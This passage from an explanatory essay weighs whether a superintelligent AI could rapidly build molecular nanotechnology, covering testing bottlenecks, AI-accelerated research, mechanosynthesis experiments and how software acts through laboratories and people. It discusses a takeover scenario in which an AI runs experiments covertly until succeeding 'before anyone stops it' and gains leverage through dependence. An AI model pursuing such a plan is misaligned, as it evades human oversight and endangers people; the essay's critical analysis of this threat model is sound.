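Skyscrapers work first time because engineers have more than a century of experience with steel and concrete and test scale models in wind tunnels. Even so, in 1978, a year after the Citicorp Center opened in New York, its structural engineer concluded that a strong wind from the wrong direction could bring it down, and welders spent weeks strengthening the joints at night. A molecular assembler would be much harder to design correctly on paper, because nobody has yet made most of its parts.

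Yudkowsky answers that human engineers are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, because it could think for much longer and learn much more from each observation. He adds that it could search a huge range of designs for one it could predict well, so it wouldn't have to predict how every molecule behaves.

Yudkowsky expects people to fail at their first critical try at controlling a dangerous AI, but expects the AI to succeed at nanotechnology quickly. These expectations can both hold because failure has different consequences in each case. In his view, people would not survive their failure, whereas an AI whose beaker did nothing would lose a few days and the price of some vials, unless someone became suspicious. The AI can therefore fail some rounds of testing, as long as it succeeds before anyone stops it.

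### How a better thinker gets by with less testing

Intelligence can reduce the number of rounds, and this is the best reply to Kelly, to Amodei's list and to the argument about first attempts. The bottleneck formula can allow for it. If the time spent on everything except thinking also shrinks, by a factor of c, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ c + s ÷ k)

If a project is 30% thinking and 70% testing, unlimited thinking speed alone makes it 1.43 times faster. Cutting the testing time to a tenth, with thinking at ordinary speed, makes it 1 ÷ (0.07 + 0.3), or 2.7, times faster. Doing both makes it about 14 times faster. An AI that chose its experiments well could therefore finish sooner than one that only thought fast.

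Suppose a chemist has 1,000 compounds, knows that exactly one of them works, and has a test that takes a day. Testing them one at a time could take 999 days. If she tests a mixture of half of them, she can rule out half the list in a day, and by repeating this she finds the right one in ten days.

She can do better still by running the tests in parallel. She gives each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten on the same day, and the pattern of positive and negative results spells out the number of the compound that works. The whole search takes one day. (This assumes that the compounds don't interfere with each other.)

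A faster method sometimes replaces a slow or impossible one. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. By about 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from its light, without needing a sample.

A better product can also need less testing. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. The trial still has to last long enough for patients to respond, and a one-year trial can't show what a drug does over decades of use, however intelligent the researchers are.

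Running ten tests in parallel takes ten sets of equipment, so the AI saves time by using more physical capacity, which more people may notice. The chemist's method also worked only because the right compound was on her list. With a new kind of machine, early experiments may show that everything on the list was wrong. An AI can't skip those experiments by running more tests at once, because it doesn't yet know which tests to run.

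### Where the money went in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, brought together many of the best physicists of the time. Less than half of its budget went to their work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson gave the project's costs up to the end of 1945 in *The New World* (1962), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission's origins.

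| Item | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly for enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, for making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Operating materials, heavy water and overheads | 167 | 9% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the explosive material, took 84% of the money. The bottleneck formula uses shares of time rather than cost, but the timetable shows a similar pattern. Everything in the uranium bomb except the uranium was ready by early May 1945, but Los Alamos did not finish the last uranium parts until late July, so faster design work on that bomb would not have made it ready any sooner.

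Better factory design might have helped a great deal. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants, each using a different method, partly because nobody knew which would work best. The project had also tried gas centrifuges and given up on them. Later centrifuges did the same work as gaseous diffusion, one of the Oak Ridge methods, with about a fiftieth of the electricity. A superintelligence in 1942 might have seen how to make centrifuges work and so shrunk the largest item in the budget. It would still have needed uranium ore, strong rotors and a factory full of machines.

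The project also offers evidence for both sides of the dispute about first attempts. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima worked even though the United States had never tested a complete one, but it followed two years of measurements on uranium and on the parts of the weapon.

The physicists had planned a similar gun-type bomb for plutonium, and early samples made in a cyclotron suggested that it would work. In 1944, Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured plutonium from a reactor and found that it released far more stray neutrons, which would have set off the reaction too early and ruined the explosion. Los Alamos had to switch to a much harder design, which it tested in the desert before using. Some physicists had suspected that reactor plutonium might cause trouble, but they needed a sample to find out how much.

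### Software has bottlenecks too

Software should be among the projects that gain most from faster thinking, because a program needs no raw materials or manufactured parts. Even so, much of the gain can disappear before the product is finished, because someone still has to review the code, test it and decide what to build.

Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time a company needs for each release. By the bottleneck formula, making coding three times as fast would raise the rate of releases by only about 36%, and even instant coding would raise it by 67%.

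Anthropic has seen the same effect in its own work. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review became a bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It has also begun to automate the review. A test on past code found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Better AI can therefore reduce delays caused by limited human attention, but it can't speed up cell growth in the same way.

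AI research is a particularly important case because the intelligence explosion depends on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits much of the most informative evidence at Anthropic's request. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

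Some staff reported a far larger gain in their own productivity, about twelvefold. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, explains the gap by noting that researchers can write and debug experiments much faster but still need time on computer clusters to run them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more computing power. After allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

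Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Unlike the bottleneck formula, this model puts no limit on the speedup, because more or better thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments. The two give similar results for small increases in labour and very different ones for large increases. The table below keeps computing power fixed and sets s at 0.55 for comparison.

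| Research labour multiplied by | Speed-up if the other steps stay fixed | Speed-up if thinking can replace some experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | about 2,000 |

In a March 2026 poll, the median member of Anthropic's research teams estimated a fourfold gain in output from AI. Both models' predictions for a gain of that size fall within METR's range, so the evidence doesn't yet show which model is more accurate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

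Even if the model without a ceiling holds for AI research, it may not hold for chemistry. AI researchers can run many of their experiments at a small scale on chips they already have, and a better algorithm lets the same chips do more. To test a new molecular machine, an AI would have to get somebody to make one.

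## Whether machines can build things atom by atom

The third premise of the nanotechnology argument is that someone or something can build molecular assemblers. Even an AI that could do all the design work and run its tests quickly couldn't build them if the chemistry didn't work. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) made the most detailed case for this premise. For the next thirty years, his supporters and critics had plenty of calculations to argue over but very few experiments.

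### A chemical reaction with a machine behind it

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. They can choose the ingredients, the temperature and the pressure, but they can't pick out one of a thousand identical spots on a surface and make only that one react. Drexler proposed that a machine should do the aiming:

1. A stiff tool carries a small reactive group, such as a pair of carbon atoms, on the end of a chemical bond.
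2. The machine moves the tool until the group is next to the chosen site.
3. It pushes the two together until a new bond forms.
4. It pulls the tool away. The old bond breaks and the group stays behind.
5. It reloads the tool and moves to the next site.

The fourth step is delicate because the group is now bonded to both the tool and the workpiece, and pulling could break either bond. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces Drexler's sketch of one solution, in which a double bond holds a carbon group to the tool. After the group bonds to the workpiece, the tool twists by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and then pulls to break the other half. Freitas explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that the machine's push or pull can supply energy that a reaction would otherwise lack.

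Heat makes every tool tremble, so a tool that places atoms has to be stiff. The typical size of the tremble is √(k_B × T ÷ stiffness), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre trembles by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tool would rarely hit the wrong one. A tool a hundredth as stiff would tremble by 0.2 nanometres and often miss. This is why Drexler and his followers favoured diamond-like materials. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the argument back to a paper Drexler published in 1981.

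*Nanosystems* describes a factory small enough to fit on a desk, with computers, conveyors and arms of many sizes. The smallest arms join molecules into parts, and larger arms join the parts together. Drexler calculated that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and that a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours, according to a mid-2010s review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

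A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One device placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to assemble it. At that rate, finishing in 10,000 seconds would take around five million billion devices. Drexler's factory therefore depends on an enormous number of tools working at once, and the plan is for earlier machines to build them.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

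Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, Smalley pointed out that the atoms in a chemical reaction all affect one another. A machine would have to control the atom it was placing and the atoms around it, so it would need several manipulators. But manipulators are made of atoms too, so they would be too thick to all fit into a space about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom that bonds to the manipulator may not come off when the machine tries to release it.

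Drexler replied, with Freitas, Merkle and others, that nobody had proposed such fingers. Many reactions have only two participants, so a machine can fix one to a surface and the other to a single tool. The remaining atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Drexler's group accepted that stickiness would hinder some reactions but denied that it would hinder all of them. Their best example was the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins one at a time and could not work if either problem were fundamental.

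Smalley made a better objection in his 2003 exchange of letters with Drexler, which Baum introduced. He agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but wrote that these work in water and can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. He thought that a dry mechanical arm would usually produce a reaction, but seldom the right one, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably was likely to be "very, very short".

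Drexler answered that the machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were supposed to meet. Chemical groups built into the tool could do what a solvent does in a flask. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the tool, the angle or the target. In a 2004 letter, he added that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, reprinted the letter in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*.

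Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley overstated the need for a liquid. But ribosomes are weak evidence that dry machines would work. The biologist in the *For FAI* discussion made a similar argument about living machinery in general. Smalley's remark about a short list was a prediction that could only be tested by trying some reactions.

According to Open Philanthropy, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of a system that builds things atom by atom. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature, though it gave the subject only two pages. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible even in principle.

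### Ten months on diamond

Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build a nanofactory. They planned first to build with diamond by mechanosynthesis, then to make complicated structures under computer control, then to run many tools in parallel, and finally to build a factory that could build another. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

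In 2023 titotal, the physicist who had criticised Yudkowsky's falling-apple example, looked into what had become of the project and found that nearly all of its work was theoretical. One typical paper used density functional theory to simulate a tool built from diamond-like cages, with two germanium atoms holding a pair of carbon atoms.

Lowering the pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface released about 3 electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy of a single chemical bond, so attaching it would be easy. Withdrawing the tool took about 5 eV, which a machine could supply by pulling. But the system had less energy if the carbon came away with the tool than if it stayed on the diamond. In simulations of the atoms' motion, the tool failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five, and a version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time.

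This was the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley had described, and it appeared in a calculation by people who wanted the tool to work. A later paper reported that the carbon stayed in place every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools could also spoil one another, either by fusing when they met or by pulling off each other's hydrogen atoms.

Only one experimental group joined the project. It was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had first encountered the project as a critic. His team spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of its surface. When a microscope tip touches silicon, researchers can repair it on the spot with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface again, but diamond is too hard for this. The team had to move the damaged tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and move it back.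 Diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200°C reliably produces large flat areas. The team turned to silicon and operated an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force alone.

The collaboration never placed a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal found hardly any papers after 2013 and described the research as fairly dead. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current pace, if anyone could build them at all, but thought the researchers had made an honest attempt at a very hard problem.

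The field was more active than it looked. Damian Allis, a chemist who had worked on it in the 2000s, later explained that the last paper had appeared in 2011 and that the work had then moved into patent applications. He was announcing *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue and colleagues, 2025), the first experimental paper on such tools from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle had joined its team.

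The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a sudden dangerous advance was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. CBN's reappearance suggests that following the field closely would require reading patents as well as journals.

### A microscope turned upside down

CBN's experiments use a variation on the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). An ordinary STM moves a sharp metal tip across a surface, less than a nanometre above it. A voltage drives electrons across the gap, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre the gap widens. The microscope moves the tip up and down to keep the current steady, and these movements trace the shape of the surface atom by atom.

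Researchers have pushed atoms around with such tips since IBM physicists spelled out the company's initials in xenon in 1990. But they seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of a tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something. This makes the tips poor tools for repeating a chemical reaction.

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of the probe and the surface. Their moving probe is blunt and ends in a flat patch of silicon, on which they build. It faces a silicon wafer sparsely covered with molecules about 0.3 nanometres high. When the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. Chemists make the molecules in bulk, so the team knows their structure exactly. To change tools, the team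 moves the probe over another molecule.

Each molecule has a rigid cage for a body and three legs that can bond to the wafer. On top is a germanium atom that holds two carbon atoms in a line, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. A typical operation goes like this:

1. The team takes an image of the building site and picks a target.
2. A higher voltage knocks off the iodine cap and leaves a highly reactive carbon end.
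3. The team lines up the carbon end with the target and sets the voltage to zero.
4. The microscope brings the two surfaces together by a set distance and separates them. If a new image shows no change, it tries again 0.05 nanometres closer.
5. The team moves to a fresh molecule and uses it to inspect the result.

In their first demonstration, Barrera and colleagues removed single hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered probe. A hydrogen atom has about 2 eV less energy on the carbon tool than on the silicon, but when the surfaces are far apart it has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV to get there. The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvin (K), or about −269°C, where the typical thermal energy is only about 0.0004 eV, so the atom would practically never cross by itself. Pushing the surfaces closer together shrinks the barrier until the atom transfers. This is mechanosynthesis as Drexler described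 it, in which movement drives a reaction that would ordinarily be driven by heat.

The team reported success in 27 of 28 trials, which is slightly flattering because it counts any trial that removed exactly one hydrogen atom, even if it was the wrong one. The tool removed the intended atom in 20 trials and a different one in seven. In the remaining trial, the tool apparently broke, and the next push stripped hydrogen from a large area. When the team tried to remove a second hydrogen atom next to the first, it succeeded in all 24 attempts and removed the intended atom in 21.

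### Carbon on silicon

Removing atoms is easier than adding them because the removed atoms can stay on the tool. In May 2026, CBN reported that it could also add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove in the silicon. They then pressed an uncapped carbon pair against the gap and withdrew the tool. The pair's bond to the germanium broke, and the pair folded down to bridge the groove.

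This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team arranged nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in an X. It also pressed carbon pairs onto pairs already in place, which produced chains of four carbon atoms across the groove, a structure nobody had reported before. The patterns survived for days, and the simple pairs for up to several weeks, while the team kept scanning them at 4 K.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on silicon without the protective layer of hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Because the results were so mixed, the team could aim for a particular arrangement only if building it took about five operations or fewer.

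The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, to hold the carbon pair more strongly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature at which nitrogen boils. Even with no failures in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The team used the tool to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. One operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, which the team removed with another tool.

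| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 (20 on target) |
| Remove a second one beside it | 4 K | 24 of 24 (21 on target) |
| Place a carbon pair | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
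| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These results answer a good part of Smalley's case. The reactions take place in a vacuum, without water or any other liquid, and a single tool holds its cargo by a single bond and usually releases it in the right place. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 article in a cryonics newsletter, argues that in these systems fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers. That is fair, although people who hope molecular machines will one day revive frozen patients are not neutral judges.

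Smalley's prediction of a short list has held up better. So far the list consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing carbon pairs and adding carbon pairs to one another. Cowie and colleagues also found that preparing the surface matters as much as choosing the tool, which is close to Smalley's point that a reaction depends on all the atoms nearby. The same tool worked 93% of the time on one silicon surface and about half the time on another.

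The experiments also bear on how much an AI could work out without testing. When the tool withdraws, either the germanium–carbon bond or the silicon–carbon bond can break. Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.200 and 5.139 eV respectively. By those figures, the carbon should come away with the tool slightly more often than not, but in the experiment it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The difference between the two strengths is smaller than the method's usual error, so bond strengths alone could not reliably predict which bond would break. A simulation of the whole movement did give the right answer, and simple reasoning about bond strengths correctly predicted what the redesigned tool would do. Good calculations can therefore greatly narrow the choice of tools, but CBN still needed hundreds of trials to find out how well each one worked.

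All of these numbers come from one company, which has filed patents on the work and wants to sell products based on it. Blue and colleagues say the underlying data are not public, though academics may ask for more. No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments, and the newsletter article lists independent replication among the open questions. The basic idea has some independent support. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used mechanical force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. CBN has also published a recipe for the redesigned tool, so another group with a suitable microscope could check its results.

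### The distance to an assembler

An assembler would have to do far more than CBN's microscope does, without most of the support the microscope relies on. The microscope works in a vacuum with less than a trillionth of normal air pressure, near the temperature of liquid helium or liquid nitrogen. It carries out one operation at a time, and each carbon placement uses up a tool molecule that chemists made in a flask. The products are flat patterns and very short chains, which have no moving parts and could not make another tool.

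Reliability is one obstacle. To build two four-carbon chains side by side, the team has to place a pair, place another beside it and then extend each of them. The chance that all four steps work is the product of the reported success rates:

184/197 × 71/73 × 45/49 × 27/32 ≈ 0.70

A 93% success rate per step is excellent for new chemistry, but at that rate 100 steps in a row would all succeed only about 0.07% of the time (0.93¹⁰⁰).

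Suppose an assembler contains 70 million atoms, about as many as a diamond cube 74 nanometres wide. Placing them two at a time would take 35 million operations. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, the machine would need an error rate of no more than about one in 50 million. At one placement a minute, the job would take 67 years, and CBN would probably be slower because it takes a new image after every small step closer.

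Error correction would make the biggest difference to reliability. If the machine could notice and undo every failure, then with a 93% success rate it would always complete 100 steps, in about 108 attempts on average. But some failures are hard to undo, like the push that stripped hydrogen from a large area. If one failure in ten ruined the product, the chance of completing 100 steps would be about 47%, compared with 0.07% without error correction, but a product that took 35 million steps would still almost certainly fail. An assembler would need reactions that almost never fail irreversibly, or a design that still works with some atoms out of place.

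Time is easier to save on paper.

| Method | Time to place 70 million atoms |
|---|---|
| One tool, two atoms at a time, one placement a minute | 67 years |
| The same with 1,000 tools | 24 days |
| One tool placing blocks of 1,000 atoms | 49 days |
| 1,000 tools placing blocks of 1,000 atoms | 70 minutes |
| One tool, two atoms at a time, at Drexler's million placements a second | 35 seconds |

Using many tools in parallel would require much better alignment than CBN has now. Its tool molecules land in random places, and some land badly. The two silicon surfaces are usually tilted by up to one degree to each other. At one degree, two tools ten micrometres apart would differ in height by about 175 nanometres, several hundred times the height of a tool. Pressing a thousand tools on a thousand chosen sites would require a regular grid and almost perfectly parallel surfaces. Chip makers position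 things very precisely over large areas, so this may be achievable, but nobody has done it for tools like these.

Using larger blocks would leave part of the work to ordinary chemistry, which can make huge numbers of identical molecules at once. The machine would still have to hold each block at the right angle and join it firmly to its neighbours. A block with a flat face that must form twenty bonds is harder to attach than a pair of carbon atoms that must form two.

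AI could help with much of this by designing tools, recognising good molecules in the images and running microscopes day and night. But the experiments would still take microscope time, and CBN has only begun to build a stock of reliable reactions. The third premise is more credible than it was when titotal looked into it, because Drexler's basic operation works. But the evidence for a machine that can build a copy of itself this way is still almost entirely theoretical.

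### Starting with proteins and DNA

Many researchers would rather start with biology, which already builds molecular machines. Open Philanthropy distinguishes this "soft" route from the "hard" route of moving atoms with a microscope. Among the experts it consulted, Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the DNA nanotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone preferred the soft route, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard one. In his 2003 reply to Smalley, Drexler proposed making simple machines from molecules that assemble themselves in solution, then using the control those machines provide to build better ones. Yudkowsky's mail-order plan takes the same approach.

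The most adaptable building method on the soft route is DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006. A designer takes one long strand of DNA and orders a couple of hundred short strands, each matching two or more separate stretches of the long one. As the mixture cools, the short strands bind to those stretches and pull them together, folding the long strand into the planned shape. Billions of copies form at once in a drop of water. Researchers have made cubes, spheres and flasks this way, and one team built a DNA device that attacked tumours in mice.

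DNA origami is much coarser than CBN's work. Rothemund could place features about six nanometres apart, roughly forty times the distance between carbon atoms in diamond. Proteins offer finer control, because a folded protein can hold a particular atom in a particular place. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. The data and methods behind AlphaFold have made this kind of design much easier.

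The ribosome shows how well soft machinery can perform. In bacteria it can add about twenty amino acids a second, with roughly one mistake in every few thousand. At one mistake in 5,000, about 94% of proteins 300 amino acids long would contain no errors. The ingredients can bump about until the right one fits, so the ribosome doesn't need a tool stiff enough to resist trembling.

| | CBN's tools | DNA origami | Designed proteins |
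|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Vacuum, 4 to 77 K | Mostly water | Mostly water |
| Precision | Single atoms | A few nanometres | Single atoms, in the best designs |
| Copies made at once | One | Billions | Billions |
| Products so far | Small patterns on silicon | Shapes and simple devices | Binders, catalysts and simple machine parts |

The soft route is therefore strong on numbers and speed, where the hard route is weakest. The soft route's main weakness is its narrow range of materials. Smalley thought that chemistry in water could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". He was a little unfair, since microscopic algae called diatoms build shells of glass and some bacteria grow magnetic crystals. But these organisms grow their minerals from dissolved ingredients and shape them with proteins, rather than placing each atom according to a blueprint.

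Nobody has shown how to get from soft machinery, such as proteins, to hard machinery. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubted that soft systems could produce hard ones. titotal wondered why a wobbly protein arm would hold a reactive tool any better than a computer-controlled microscope, and how the arm would keep two tools from sticking together. Water is also a problem, because the bare carbon end of CBN's tool is so reactive that the team exposes it only in a vacuum. In a beaker, it would almost certainly react with the first suitable molecule it touched.

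A designer could choose gentler reactions that work in water, or could use proteins to build a sealed, dry chamber and put the hard machinery inside. Neither idea breaks any law of physics. In 2016 chemists at the University of Manchester built a molecular arm that picks up a small cargo molecule, swings it to another position and puts it down. The arm works in solution and moves when the chemists change the acidity. It is a step towards machines that handle molecules, but it carries its cargo only about two nanometres and does not build anything. In Yudkowsky's plan, getting from a device like that to a working assembler takes about a week.

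## How a computer program gets physical work done

Even if molecular assemblers are possible, someone has to make the first ones. The fourth premise of the nanotechnology argument is that an AI could get existing people and equipment to do it. People who find that absurd often object that a computer program has no body, so it can't do anything physical unless someone does it on its behalf.

### Why "it has no body" is a weak objection

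The objection is roughly true but not very reassuring, because people often get physical work done through others. An architect may never lay a brick, and the head of a shipping line moves millions of tonnes of cargo without lifting any of it. Both work by sending words and numbers to people and machines that act on them. A program can send the same words and numbers, and for simple jobs many programs already do. Warehouse software orders more stock when supplies run low, and a thermostat turns on the boiler automatically.

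Software can move matter through at least five ordinary channels.

| Channel | Who has to cooperate | How fast feedback comes back | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising people | Whoever acts on the advice | Minutes to years, if the person reports back | The person ignores or misunderstands the advice |
| Paying people | The worker, a payment company and whoever holds the account | Hours to weeks | The worker refuses, or the bank stops the payment |
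| Ordering goods and services | A supplier, a carrier and someone to take delivery | Days to months | Shortages, customer checks, customs |
| Running an automated laboratory | The laboratory's owner, technicians and suppliers | Hours to days for each round | A breakdown, an empty bottle, a rejected design |
| Controlling a robot | The robot's owner and whoever charges and repairs it | Fractions of a second from the sensors, but often much longer for the AI to respond | A collision, a flat battery, the off switch |

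Being able to use a channel gives a program only limited control over it. Anyone with a phone can call a taxi, but the driver decides whether to come and can refuse a dangerous request. Similarly, a program with an account at a laboratory can direct a small part of the laboratory's equipment, on the laboratory's terms, until someone closes the account.

A program with money could buy more physical work, but only from people willing to sell it. It could also gain access by being useful, since people trust a contractor who does good work, and an organisation that relies on an AI for everything may find it hard to refuse its requests. The objection that a program has no body doesn't account for any of this. A critic of a particular plan would do better to name the person or machine that has to cooperate and explain why they might not.

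### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

OpenAI showed in detail how a program can get work done through a laboratory by connecting GPT-5, a model it had released in August 2025, to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the task, which was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, scientists break open bacteria, keep the machinery that builds proteins, and add DNA, salts and a source of energy. The mixture then makes whatever protein the DNA encodes, without living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the amount from its brightness.

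GPT-5 chose the ingredients. Robots combined them in plastic plates, each holding four copies each of 78 mixtures. They usually left the plates for 20 hours, then measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

People did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that the robots followed, loaded the chemicals and changed some of the solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately. Halfway through, they switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. At about the same time, the team gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but it is hard to say how much each change contributed because so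 many happened at once.

The published figures suggest that roughly half of the final saving came from using less extract and DNA. Those two ingredients accounted for over 90% of the cost of the previous record. The new recipe used 25% extract instead of 30%, and about 40% less DNA. These amounts were standard across the project's reactions, and GPT-5 did not vary them. With the old yield and chemicals, they would have brought the price down to about $560 a gram. The other half of the saving came from cheaper chemicals and a 27% higher yield, and GPT-5 deserves much of the credit for those. It may deserve some for the first half too, since a mixture with less extract and DNA would normally make less protein.

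GPT-5 also showed how much a model can contribute to a laboratory from reading alone. It suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made the previous record possible before it had seen the paper on that record. It made basic design errors in only two of the 480 plates in the main series. In one of them, a unit conversion error left each mixture with only two kinds of sugar.

GPT-5 could use only approved ingredients in permitted amounts, and a program checked each design before the laboratory's robots ran it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators.

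The project took six months, although six 20-hour incubations add up to only five days. Some rounds had more than a hundred plates, and people had to order new chemicals and fix solutions that kept forming solids. The bottleneck formula implies that a faster thinker would have saved little of that time unless it had also needed fewer tests.

The experiment resembles the start of Yudkowsky's beaker plan, in which an AI gets laboratories to make proteins for it. But GPT-5 was trying to make more of a protein that biologists already knew how to make. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see on a standard test. A superintelligence might have needed far fewer than 36,000 mixtures, but nobody knows how many.

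### The laboratory that misread its own results

An automated laboratory can also draw the wrong conclusion when nobody is there to notice. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported in the journal Nature that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and baked the powders, and more software identified the products from X-ray measurements.

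Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues reviewed the results in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Much of the X-ray analysis was too poor to identify the products. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The predicted structures had each element in its own position, so a known disordered material could be mistaken for a new, ordered one. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better.

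A-Lab's robots mixed and baked powders for 17 days with little help. Its software was worse at judging what they had made. Today's models might do that better, but the same mistake would be serious in any plan with several stages, because an AI that wrongly believed its first-stage machine worked would design the second stage to rely on it.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

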